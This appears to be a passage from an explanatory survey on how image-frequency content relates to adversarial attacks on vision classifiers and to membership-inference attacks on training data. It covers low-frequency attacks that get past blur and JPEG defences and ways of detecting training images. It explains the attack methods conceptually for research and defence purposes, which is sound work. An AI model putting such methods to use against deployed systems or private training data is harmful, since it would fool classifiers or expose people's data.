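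The attack method also affects which frequencies a perturbation contains. If the most harmful change to a row of pixels is a smooth wave with one cycle, PGD turns it into a block of equal increases followed by a block of equal decreases, because it moves every pixel by the same amount. The sharp edges put about 19 percent of the pattern's energy at 3, 5, 7 and higher odd numbers of cycles. Some of the fine detail in these perturbations therefore comes from the attack's arithmetic and not from the network. Maiya and colleagues point out this effect. Attacks that limit the sum of squared changes don't produce it, and they saw similar differences between datasets with those attacks.

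The choice of measure can even change which frequencies a perturbation seems to use. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) repeatedly split pictures into coarser and finer bands and calculated the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked versions of each band. They concluded that perturbations are mostly in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands. But cosine similarity depends on how strong the picture itself is in each band. Adding unrelated noise with an energy of 1 to a band with an energy of 100 gives a similarity of 0.995, while adding it to a band with an energy of 1 gives 0.71. A perturbation with equal energy in every band would therefore seem to be concentrated in the bands where the picture was weakest.

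### Attacks that use only coarse patterns

A perturbation's spectrum shows which frequencies the attacker used, but not whether others would have worked. To find that out, researchers have to restrict which frequencies the attacker can use.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with perturbations built only from the lowest-frequency waves. Their attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The frequencies in the table follow from the number of waves they kept.

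| Highest frequency allowed (cycles per image) | Numbers the attacker can adjust | Attacks that succeed | Mean squared change, relative to no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 150,528 | 100% | 1 |
| 14 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 588 | 95.5% | 5.8 |
| 3 | 147 | 56.0% | 5.6 |

The attack still succeeded every time when it was limited to waves of at most 14 cycles. A typical pixel had to change by about 1.6 times as much, but Guo and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible. Attacks on an ordinary network therefore benefit from fine detail but don't require it.

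Coarse patterns even help an attacker who can't see inside the network and has to try random changes. There are more fine, high-frequency waves than coarse ones, so an unrestricted search mostly finds fine perturbations. Guo and colleagues found that random coarse noise fooled the network more often than random noise of the same size spread across all frequencies. Restricting one well-known search to coarse patterns cut the queries it needed to about 1,000, a quarter of the usual number. The same method fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service.

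Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency attacks have an advantage because of the frequencies themselves or because there are fewer directions to search. They limited attackers to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, and low frequencies always worked best. Their targets included the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Each defence cleaned up the picture, for example by smoothing it or removing noise with a trained program, before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Against low-frequency attacks, the defended networks were about as vulnerable as undefended ones, and the winning defence's clean-up step gave no protection.

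These results have limits. In the main comparisons, Sharma and colleagues kept 128 waves in each direction of a 299-pixel picture, with frequencies up to about 64 cycles per image, so the "low" frequencies again included the whole human channel. At the competition's size limit of 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet, people could see the coarse perturbations. Restricting attacks to low frequencies also gave no advantage on CIFAR-10, or against undefended networks, where unrestricted attacks did better.

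Results on newer models are mixed. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that attacks limited to low frequencies are inefficient against CLIP. But when Wani and colleagues attacked vision-language models with a size limit of 8/255, low-frequency attacks succeeded 79 percent of the time and high-frequency ones 82 percent. Both findings can be true, since a generous size limit can make up for a less efficient attack. Some new attacks produce coarse perturbations without an explicit frequency limit. The method in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) adjusts a compressed description of the picture instead of its pixels, and the program that turns the description back into a picture produces mostly smooth changes.

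### Filtering as a defence

If a defender blurs every picture before classifying it, an attack designed for the unblurred network may fail. But an attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the calculation. Let T be the filter and L the network's loss. The attacker then needs the gradient of L(T(x)), which is

Tᵀ ∇L(T(x))

where Tᵀ is the transpose of the filter. For a hard-cutoff low-pass filter, Tᵀ is the same as T, so the gradient contains only frequencies that the filter lets through. The calculation directs the attack to the remaining band automatically.

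The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows the effect. It adds a coarse score (left pixels minus right pixels) to a fine score. For the row [12, 8, 6, 2], the pattern [−6, 6, −6, 6] changed its answer by reversing the fine score. A filter that averages the pixels in pairs would remove both this pattern and the fine score. But the attacker can add [−4, −4, 4, 4] instead, which the filter leaves untouched. The coarse score then falls from 12 to −4, and the answer changes. This pattern changes each pixel by only 4, compared with 6 for the first.

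Ordinary networks aren't robust to changes in their coarse input, so the filter doesn't protect them from coarse perturbations. Yin and colleagues predicted that attackers would easily find low-frequency errors, because the heat maps showed that a normally trained network is sensitive at all but the very lowest frequencies. They therefore argued that nobody should expect JPEG compression to stop a determined attacker. Guo and colleagues' coarse perturbations got past JPEG compression even though the attacker didn't know which defence was in use.

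This affects how to read the results of Chen and colleagues, who suggest that simply filtering out the middle and high frequencies can make convolutional networks less vulnerable. They computed their attacks on the unfiltered network and applied the filter afterwards, so their peak accuracy of about 40 percent applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. An attacker who does would probably push it much lower. The defence in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* is based on a similar observation, that CLIP's internal description of an attacked picture changes abruptly when a filter removes the middle and high frequencies, while its description of a clean picture stays stable. An attacker might avoid this change by using coarser patterns, but the perturbation would have to be larger.

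### Training networks on coarse content

Filtering the training pictures goes further because it prevents the network from learning from fine detail. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with no detail above 8 cycles in either direction. They compared it with an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, attacking all three with 20 steps of PGD at the 8/255 limit.

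| Training | Accuracy with detail up to 4 cycles | Up to 8 cycles | Full pictures | Full pictures under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.93% | 46.71% | 94.43% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on filtered pictures | 45.29% | 91.45% | 92.03% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 57.82% | 78.63% | 81.98% | 51.69% |

The network trained on filtered pictures and the adversarially trained network both got nearly all of their accuracy from detail up to 8 cycles, but the attack fooled the filter-trained network on almost every picture and the adversarially trained one on fewer than half. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where accuracy under attack was 0 percent on both after filtered training, and 27.81 and 23.33 percent respectively after adversarial training. The attacks on the filter-trained networks had also shifted mostly into the frequency band that those networks had learned to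 use.

One objection is that the two networks don't use quite the same information. With only 4 cycles left, the adversarially trained network did 12.5 points better, so it may depend on even coarser structure. A network trained with a lower cutoff might have been somewhat more robust. But that difference alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 51.69 to 0.05 percent.

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed the network's sensitivity directly and left the pictures alone. Their method, Jacobian frequency regularisation, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would matter. They take its Fourier transform and calculate

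B = M₁^α₁ × M₂^α₂ × … × Mₗ^αₗ

where M₁ to Mₗ are the amplitudes from the lowest frequency to the highest, and the exponents fall evenly from 1 to −1. With three frequencies, B is simply M₁/M₃, the ratio of the lowest to the highest. Training then minimises the usual loss minus a small multiple of log B, which rewards the network for being more sensitive to coarse changes than to fine ones.

They also combined this reward with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute because it finds each perturbation in a single step. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack.

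| Training | Ordinary pictures | Under attack | Fog | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0% | 86.2% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary, with the reward | 93.1% | 0% | 86.6% | 54.3% |
| One-step adversarial | 84.8% | 0.01% | 63.0% | 69.4% |
| One-step adversarial, with the reward | 79.9% | 46.3% | 56.6% | 76.6% |
| Many-step adversarial | 79.3% | 49.6% | 56.4% | 75.2% |

Alone, the reward improved accuracy on noisy pictures but gave no resistance to attack. Combined with one-step adversarial training, it raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 46.3 percent, close to that of the much slower many-step training. The reward also produced the familiar trade-off between accuracy on noise and accuracy on fog. Reversing it to favour fine detail raised accuracy on fog from 63.0 to 67.2 percent and lowered accuracy on Gaussian noise from 69.4 to 62.9 percent.

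The frequency reward may have helped mainly by preventing a failure of one-step training, so the jump to 46.3 percent is not clear evidence that sensitivity to coarse content makes networks robust. Without the reward, the network was 85.1 percent accurate against one-step attacks but 0.01 percent accurate against PGD, so it had learned to resist only the weak attack it trained on. GradAlign, another addition to one-step training, does not target frequency, and it reached 47.0 percent. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, GradAlign reached 46.6 percent, while the frequency reward averaged only 19.6 percent and varied widely between runs.

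Maiya and colleagues trained networks on adversarial perturbations from one frequency band at a time, and the networks became robust to attacks in the same band, including the lowest. Yin and colleagues had earlier found that training on random noise with the spectrum of fog made networks worse on real fog. Together, these results suggest that networks can learn to resist low-frequency attacks by training on the attacks themselves, but that training on noise with matching frequencies is not enough.

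### Networks guided by the brain

Shao and colleagues carried out the most direct test of whether reliance on particular frequencies causes robustness. They started with networks already known to be more robust, which their group had trained using a method called neural guidance. This method trains a ResNet-18 to classify pictures while also making its second-to-last layer match the brain activity of people looking at pictures. They used seven such networks, each matched to a different region along the human brain's pathway for recognising objects. Networks matched to later regions were more robust. Control networks trained on random signals, or on brain responses to the wrong pictures, didn't show the same benefit.

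The researchers then measured the spectra of each network's PGD perturbations and compared them with the network's robustness. They used Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when they are exactly opposite.

| Frequencies (cycles per image) | Correlation between share of perturbation power and robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
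| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 is limited evidence that networks become robust by using the same frequencies as people. It comes from only ten networks, and each network's shares must add up to 100 percent, so a rise in one band forces a fall elsewhere. Anything else that changes steadily from early to later brain regions would give a similar correlation.

So Shao and colleagues trained new networks to use particular bands, without any brain data. In 30 or 50 percent of the training pictures, they scrambled the phases of all waves outside the chosen band. Scrambling shifts each wave without changing its strength, so the other bands keep their normal energy but no longer show the object. They trained five networks for each condition and tested them on unscrambled pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, with attacks from 1/255 to 7/255.

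Training towards the human channel made networks less robust than ordinary ones, and scrambling more of the pictures reduced robustness further. Training towards low frequencies gave about the same robustness as ordinary training or slightly more. This held whether the preserved band stopped at 3.5 cycles or faded out gradually like a blur, as in Jang and Tong's training. Training on a mixture of pictures that preserved the human channel and pictures that preserved the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness, although guided networks rely more on both.

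The training moved the spectra of the networks' perturbations towards the chosen bands, as intended. The spectra moved much further in the networks trained towards low frequencies than in the brain-guided networks, but robustness improved much less. If reliance on low frequencies were the main cause of the brain-guided networks' robustness, the larger shift should have produced at least as large a gain.

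The researchers also tested whether robustness depends on the human channel. Scrambling only that channel during training reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. When they pushed networks towards low frequencies with ordinary filtering instead of scrambling, robustness didn't improve.

Finally, Shao and colleagues compared how the networks and one person's brain represented 1,000 pictures. They calculated how different each pair of pictures was in a network's second-to-last layer and in the person's brain scans, then compared the two sets of differences. Most of the frequency-trained networks matched the brain scans barely better than ordinary networks did. The researchers conclude that a change in frequency reliance is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations, not the main reason for the robustness. They suggest that the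 robustness may instead come from how the network arranges its categories, with pictures of the same object grouped tightly and easy to separate from others.

It is still unclear why training towards the human channel does harm. Scrambling the coarse content may teach a network to depend on waves between 28 and 56 cycles, which are faint in photographs and therefore brittle. People may be able to use the same band safely because they combine its details in ways these networks don't.

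The experiment is also limited because it used one small architecture and changed frequency reliance only through the training pictures. In the brain, some of the preference for certain frequencies may come from how the visual system is built. Shao and colleagues mention an earlier study that increased robustness by placing a fixed blur in front of a network. But they point out that such a layer also changes the gradients the attacker uses, so part of the gain could come from a weaker attack.

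### Sensitivity and reliance

Shao and colleagues treat the spectrum of a perturbation as a measure of which frequencies a network relies on. This is reasonable for comparing similar networks, and the spectra moved as expected when the researchers changed the training. But the spectrum can be a badly wrong measure of how much a network relies on each frequency band.

For the linear classifier described earlier, which gives each wave a weight, the most effective perturbation with a limited sum of squares has amplitudes proportional to the weights. Suppose a photograph has a wave of amplitude 16 at 1 cycle and a wave of amplitude 1 at 16 cycles, as is typical, and the classifier gives them weights of 1 and 2. The coarse wave contributes 16 to the score and the fine wave contributes 2, so the coarse wave supplies 89 percent of the evidence. But the perturbation's fine wave has twice the amplitude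 of its coarse wave, and therefore four times the energy, so 80 percent of the perturbation's energy is fine. The perturbation depends only on the weights, which measure the classifier's sensitivity to each wave, while the classifier's reliance on a wave also depends on how strong that wave is in the picture.

A network can therefore be easiest to attack through fine detail even if it classifies pictures mostly by coarse content. This would explain why an ordinary network can keep most of its accuracy on moderately filtered pictures while attackers exploit the detail that the filter removes.

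Measuring reliance and robustness with the same attack can also bias the comparison between networks. Shao and colleagues analysed only successful perturbations. The attack fails on many pictures when the network is robust, so that network's spectrum comes from the minority on which it was easiest to fool, while a fragile network's spectrum comes from nearly all the pictures. Some of the difference between the spectra may therefore be due to the different sets of pictures. Comparing the networks only on pictures for which every attack succeeded would remove this bias.

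### Adversarial robustness in 2026

The standard benchmark for adversarial robustness is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. Bunzel lists the leading result in each of the leaderboard's four main categories, and all four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small deviations of its internal features from their average values.

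| Dataset and limit on the attack | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, sum-of-squares norm of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% |

None of these networks is robust by ordinary standards. The best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a quarter of pictures under attacks that people can hardly see. The best ImageNet network is 12.2 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the best conventional network.

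Much of the progress has come from more training data and larger networks. *Initial Query* reproduces an older leaderboard in which the two leading CIFAR-10 methods of 2023 both trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the original training set. MixedNUTS, another leading method, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one to lose less accuracy on unaltered pictures. Of all the networks tested against the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, it came closest to the best conventional network, 4.27 points behind. The newest network in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not reflect the best researchers could now achieve.

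## Does lost confidence reveal the training images?

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on scans of patients with a certain disease. Anyone who works out that a person's scan was among the training images learns that the person had the disease. Membership inference means working out whether an image was used in training. Researchers call the training images members and all other images non-members.

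In *Res-MIA*, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026) proposed identifying training images by removing fine detail from an image step by step and measuring how much confidence the classifier loses. They reported in January that the classifier lost more confidence on training images than on other images. In October, they tested the idea more carefully and found that it worked less well than checking the classifier's confidence in the original image.

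### How to measure an attack

Membership inference is possible because networks usually do better on the images they trained on. The generalisation gap is a network's accuracy on its training images minus its accuracy on new ones. A network that classifies 100 percent of its training images and 55 percent of new images correctly has a gap of 45 points. An attacker who guesses that the images the network gets right are training images, and the rest are not, would be right about all the training images and 45 percent of the new ones.

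Confidence allows finer guesses. The simplest attack sends an image x to the network once and calls it a member if

f_y(x) ≥ τ

where f_y(x) is the network's confidence in the correct or predicted class y, and τ is a threshold that the attacker chooses.

Researchers often measure an attack by its AUC, the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. If two members have confidences of 0.99 and 0.90, and two non-members have 0.95 and 0.60, the member has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

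A good AUC doesn't mean the attacker can be sure about anyone. Researchers also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only, say, 0.1 percent of non-members. Even that can be too many, because members are usually a small part of the population, as Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) point out in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people are members, and an attack finds 8 percent of them at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. It correctly flags 80 members and wrongly flags 99 non-members. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, about 99 percent of the people the same attack flagged would be members.

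The strongest standard attack is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many "shadow" networks similar to the target, half of them with the image and half without it. LiRA converts each network's confidence p to log(p/(1 − p)), fits one bell curve to each half, and checks which curve better matches the target's response. This corrects for some images being easier to classify than others. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, compared LiRA with a confidence threshold on CIFAR-100.

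| Attack | Accuracy with equal numbers of members and non-members | Members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 75.62% | 0.08% |
| LiRA | 80.31% | 25.71% |

The two attacks are about equally accurate on average, but at a low false positive rate the threshold does no better than guessing. Li and colleagues explain this with a memorisation score, which is the chance that a network classifies an image correctly when it trained on that image, minus the chance when it didn't. Images with high scores tend to be unusual. A network is often less confident about an unusual image it has memorised than about an easy one it has never seen, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the easy non-members also excludes the memorised images.

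### The case for fine detail

An attack that could pick out memorised images without training any shadow networks would therefore be valuable. The argument that blurring can do this has three steps:

1. A network recognises the images it has memorised by their fine detail, and new images more by their coarse content.
2. Removing fine detail therefore costs memorised images more confidence.
3. The amount of confidence an image loses therefore shows whether it was a training image, and does so better than the confidence it started with.

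In their October paper, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki base the first step of their argument on research into spectral bias and brittle features, but neither supports it well. Spectral bias concerns how rapidly a network's output varies with its input, not the fine detail in an image. Brittle features, by definition, also help classify new images, so a network should use them whether or not an image was in its training set.

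The shuffled-label experiment by Wang and colleagues is better support. In it, a network that had memorised its training images barely recognised coarse versions of them. But showing that fine detail is special would require comparing blurring with another change of the same size, such as a shift in colour.

The third step can fail even if the second is true on average. If members typically lose 0.40 in confidence and non-members 0.35, but individual losses range from 0 to 0.9, an image's loss is weak evidence of whether it was in the training set.

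Classifiers also tend to start with higher confidence on members, so their confidence can fall further. If heavy blurring brings confidence down to 0.10 on every image, it drops by 0.89 for a member that started at 0.99 and by 0.70 for a non-member that started at 0.80. The size of the drop then separates the two only because their starting confidence already differed.

### Five steps down to one colour

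Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki attacked a network trained by federated learning. In federated learning, several data owners, called clients, each train a copy of a shared network on their own data and send only the updated weights to a server, which averages them. The finished network was still trained on all the clients' data and may leak information about it.

In their January experiment, ten simulated clients held 5,000 CIFAR-10 images each and trained a ResNet-18 that got about 85 percent of test images right. The attack had to tell 1,000 training images from 1,000 test images. For each one, the attacker records the class y* that the network predicts for the original image x₀, then shrinks the image by average pooling and enlarges it again by copying pixels. Repeating this five times gives x₁ to x₅, each coarser than the last. The score is the average confidence lost per step,

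S = (1/K) Σₖ (cₖ₋₁ − cₖ)

where K is the number of steps and cₖ is the confidence in y* after step k.

| Attack | AUC | Non-members wrongly flagged when the attack finds 80% of members |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.75 | 38% |
| Entropy threshold (how evenly the network spreads its probability) | 0.68 | 45% |
| Res-MIA | 0.88 | 19% |

The researchers concluded that memorised fine detail plays a critical role in leaking membership, and recommended training networks to rely less on it.

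The score doesn't measure how quickly confidence falls, however. With five steps, the sum is (c₀ − c₁) + (c₁ − c₂) + (c₂ − c₃) + (c₃ − c₄) + (c₄ − c₅), and everything cancels except the first and last terms. The score is just

S = (c₀ − c₅)/5

as Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki note themselves. An image that loses all its confidence at the first step gets the same score as one that keeps it until the last.

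Five halvings take a CIFAR-10 image from 32 pixels across to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so x₅ is a flat square of the image's average colour, without shapes or fine detail. The confidence c₅ is the network's confidence that this square belongs to a class such as "frog". If c₅ were the same for every image, the score would rank images exactly as the first confidence does, and its AUC would again be 0.75. The rise to 0.88 would therefore have to come from the network's responses to flat colours. Average colour might help a little, for instance by indicating which images were easy to classify, but it seems unlikely to help that much.

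Reaching a single colour also requires larger blocks at each step. Pooling the row [12, 8, 6, 2] in pairs and copying gives [10, 10, 4, 4]. Doing the same again changes nothing, because the two values in each pair are already equal. Getting [7, 7, 7, 7] requires blocks of four. So the block size has to double each time, from 2 pixels to 32, although the published formula shows the same pooling operation at every step.

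One of the January results doesn't fit this procedure. When the researchers enlarged the images by bilinear interpolation instead of copying pixels, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.72. They suggest that smoother enlargement partly hides the loss of detail. But the two AUCs should have been almost identical, because both methods turn a single pixel into the same flat square and the score depends only on the first and last images. The difference would make more sense if the block size had stayed at 2, because repeated bilinear enlargement keeps blurring an image while repeated copying leaves it unchanged. In that case, the 0.88 would come from removing only the finest detail.

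### Testing the idea band by band

For the October test, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki replaced pooling with a soft low-pass filter and lowered its cutoff from 16 cycles per image to 1 in up to eight steps. They used two federated ResNet-18s. The first trained normally on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and had a generalisation gap of 5.4 points. To make the second memorise as much as possible, they trained it on only 5,000 images, without the usual random crops and flips. It correctly classified 100 percent of its training images but only 54.9 percent of test images. The researchers calculated the confidence threshold and the decay scores from the same queries on the same images, so neither had an advantage.

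| Network | Score | AUC | Members found at a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Confidence threshold | 0.537 | 0.9% |
| Normal | Best decay score | 0.513 | 1.0% |
| Overfit | Confidence threshold | 0.943 | 2.1% |
| Overfit | Best decay score | 0.735 | 6.5% |

The decay score had a lower AUC on both networks. The choice of filter didn't explain this, since average pooling, the method used in January, had an AUC of only 0.521 on the normal network.

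The researchers then tried 1,206 other scores, based on measurements such as entropy, the gap between the two most probable classes, and the number of steps before the prediction changed. They used half of the images to choose the best score and the other half to test it. On the overfit network, it reached 0.941, about the same as the threshold.

On the normal network, the chosen score had an AUC of 0.518 on the first half and 0.563 on the second. The second figure is higher than the threshold's 0.537, but the researchers treat it as noise, probably correctly. With 500 members and 500 non-members, chance typically moves an AUC by about 0.02. The best score also differed between training runs, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers used all the images. A weighted combination of all the measurements did no better than the threshold either, with AUCs of 0.499 on the normal network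 and 0.937 on the overfit one.

This is good evidence that blurring gives an attacker little information beyond the first confidence on these two networks. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki go further and suggest that the threshold is close to the best an attacker can do with so few queries. That could only be true for attackers who don't train shadow networks, because LiRA, which uses them, can also work from a single response by the target and finds far more members at low false positive rates.

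### Why the signal gets weaker

On the overfit network, the gap between the average confidence of members and non-members grew over the first three steps, but the attack became less accurate because the variation between images grew faster. The spread in this table is a standard deviation, calculated by dividing the gap by the researchers' reported ratio of gap to spread.

| Filtering step | Average member confidence minus average non-member confidence | Spread | Gap ÷ spread | AUC of the confidence at that step |
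|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.216 | 0.147 | 1.47 | 0.943 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.156 | 1.45 | 0.940 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.190 | 1.40 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.294 | 0.272 | 1.08 | 0.789 |
| 4 | 0.164 | 0.380 | 0.43 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.504 |

By the third step, with a cutoff of about 7 cycles per image, the gap had grown by 36 percent and the spread by about 84 percent. The normal network showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

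The growing gap contradicts the fine-detail account, although Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki write that it is exactly what the account predicts. If members lost more confidence than non-members, their lead would shrink. Instead it grew from 0.216 to 0.294, so non-members lost about 0.08 more. Non-members also tended to lose more at each of the three finest steps, where scoring images by the confidence lost gave AUCs of 0.457, 0.413 and 0.464, all below 0.5. On this network, the second step of the argument is therefore wrong about the finest detail.

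By the sixth step, members have lost about 0.20 more confidence than non-members. But they started 0.216 higher, so both groups end at about the same average confidence.

Subtracting the last confidence also makes the ranking worse. After heavy filtering, a network's confidence depends mostly on colour, which varies a lot between images and has little to do with whether an image was in the training set. For example, if confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.50 on a training image and from 0.75 to 0.10 on an unseen image, the first confidences rank the two correctly. But the training image loses 0.45 and the unseen image loses 0.65, so the decay score rates the unseen image as more likely to be a training image. Dividing each loss by the starting confidence should correct for training images starting higher, but it gave an AUC of 0.500 on the normal network, which is no better than chance.

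The decay score did have one advantage on the overfit network, where it identified 6.5 percent of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for the threshold. A few members may lose confidence in an unusual way that the first response doesn't show. But 1 percent of 1,000 non-members is only ten images, so both figures depend heavily on which ten happened to score highest. The researchers think the finding is worth following up but don't consider it a reason to use the attack.

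They also tested whether the network's extra confidence in members depends on an image's phases or its amplitudes. They combined each image's phases with the amplitudes of one fixed photograph, then combined each image's amplitudes with the photograph's phases. On the overfit network, the threshold's AUC fell from 0.943 to 0.567 when they kept the image's phases and to 0.492 when they kept its amplitudes. On the normal network, both figures were close to 0.5.

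They conclude that membership depends on the whole image and not on the energy in any frequency band. The result shows that energy alone isn't enough to identify members, but it can't show how much fine detail matters, because both combinations changed coarse and fine waves together and produced strange-looking pictures. Scrambling the phases of only the fine waves, and then of only the coarse ones, would test the role of fine detail more directly.

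### What remains unexplained

The January and October networks had the same design and learned from the same kind of images, but the results point in opposite directions.

| | January | October, normal | October, overfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Training accuracy | Not reported | 97.2% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | About 85% | 91.7% | 54.9% |
| AUC of the confidence threshold | 0.75 | 0.537 | 0.943 |
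| AUC of the decay score | 0.88 | 0.513 | 0.735 |

The threshold's AUC suggests that the January network overfitted more than the normal October network and less than the other October network. For both papers' results to hold, the decay score would have to be worse than the threshold at both extremes and much better in between. This is possible, and training networks with gaps between 5 and 45 points would settle it. But the need for such a pattern, together with the odd result for bilinear enlargement, makes the October findings more credible. However, the October paper doesn't rerun the January attack on the January network or explain the 0.88.

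The overfit network's AUCs reportedly varied by 0.000 between runs, which suggests that the researchers trained only one such network. Both papers used only CIFAR-10, and neither tested larger photographs, vision transformers or clients with different kinds of images.

Other ways of altering an image may work better than blurring. Li and colleagues found that querying a network with ten cropped and flipped copies of an image improved LiRA if the network had trained on such copies, and made it worse if it hadn't. Neither October network had trained on blurred images, so it makes sense that blurred copies didn't help. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, report a strong attack that counts the steps needed to compute an adversarial perturbation for the image. So a network's response to small changes may help reveal whether it trained on an image, even if its response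 to blurring adds nothing useful.

Given the October results, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki no longer recommend defences that target fine detail, and see no reason to expect anti-aliasing inside the network to help. They favour methods that limit how closely a network can fit any single image. Jebreel and Sánchez found that common measures against overfitting, such as more varied changes to the training images, greatly weakened LiRA without making the networks less accurate. The images that LiRA flagged at very low false positive rates also differed widely between training runs. But Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* that even networks that don't overfit can leak a small part of their training data.

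### Networks that rely less on fine detail

Adversarially trained networks usually leak more about their training images than ordinary networks do, even though they are much less sensitive to fine noise. If reliance on fine detail caused the leak, they should leak less. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) used a confidence threshold to tell CIFAR-10 training images from an equal number of images not used in training. It was right 57 percent of the time on an ordinary network and 75 percent on an adversarially trained one. Accuracy rose with the limit on perturbations in training, from 64 percent at 2/255 to 69 percent at 4/255 and 75 percent at 8/255.

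Song and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes a network keep the same answer throughout a region around each training image, which gives each image more influence. To check this, they removed ten images from the training set, retrained the network and measured how much its confidence in those images changed. They did this six times, using 60 images in total, and the changes were larger for the adversarially trained network. But robustness doesn't always increase the leak. On a dataset of clothing pictures, networks with mathematically guaranteed robustness leaked less than the ordinary network, apparently because they had fitted their training images poorly.

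Hayes (2020) proved in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* that, for a simple type of data, adversarial training can increase or decrease overfitting, and with it the leak, depending on the size of the perturbations and the number of training examples. Li and colleagues later repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with LiRA. One of their methods, AWP, also perturbs the network's weights during adversarial training.

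| Training | Accuracy under attack | Generalisation gap | Members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 7.2 points | 8.2% |
| Ordinary, with noise added to the images | Not reported | 7.4 points | 8.3% |
| Adversarial | 38.8% | 17.0 points | 23.8% |
| Adversarial, with AWP | 45.9% | 10.6 points | 10.6% |

The network trained with AWP was more robust than the one trained with standard adversarial training but leaked less than half as much, so a more robust network doesn't have to leak more. *DeMem* (2024) describes a form of adversarial training that reduces the leak while keeping robustness about the same.

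Adversarial training changes too many things at once to show how reliance on fine detail affects the leak. In this table, the leak rises with the generalisation gap, so the gap could explain the differences without frequency playing a part. The network trained with noise is a better comparison because its gap was almost the same as the ordinary network's. Noise training is known to make networks less sensitive to fine detail, yet this network leaked just as much. The noise may have been too weak to change its sensitivity much, since Li and colleagues chose the strength to keep accuracy high. Measuring these networks' frequency sensitivity along with their leaks would show whether the two are related.

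Relying on brittle features may protect privacy against a different attack, model inversion, which tries to reconstruct what the people in the training images look like instead of testing whether a given image was among them. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, trained a face classifier to favour brittle features, and the share of reconstructions that another network could match to the right person fell from 84 to 6.5 percent. The classifier also became more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Similarly, *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023) found that adversarially trained face classifiers leaked slightly more about people's apparent gender than ordinary ones. These results are the opposite of what the January paper's advice suggests, but they aren't direct evidence about membership, because an image can be easy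 to identify as a member and still be hard to reconstruct.

### Diffusion models

Fine detail also makes membership inference less accurate on diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Attackers usually measure how well the model restores a picture and treat a small error as a sign of membership. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective*, found that these models restore fine detail less reliably than coarse content, so detailed pictures get larger errors whether or not they are members. The attacks therefore miss detailed members and wrongly flag smooth non-members. Lian and colleagues reduced the high frequencies to a fifth of their strength before measuring the error. For one attack on a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion further trained on a small set of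 photographs, this raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.98, and the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1 percent from 4.8 to 42 percent. Coarse content therefore gives the clearer sign of membership in these models. The filter helped only modestly with the original Stable Diffusion, on which existing attacks already perform poorly.

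## Does removing detail protect the people in a picture?

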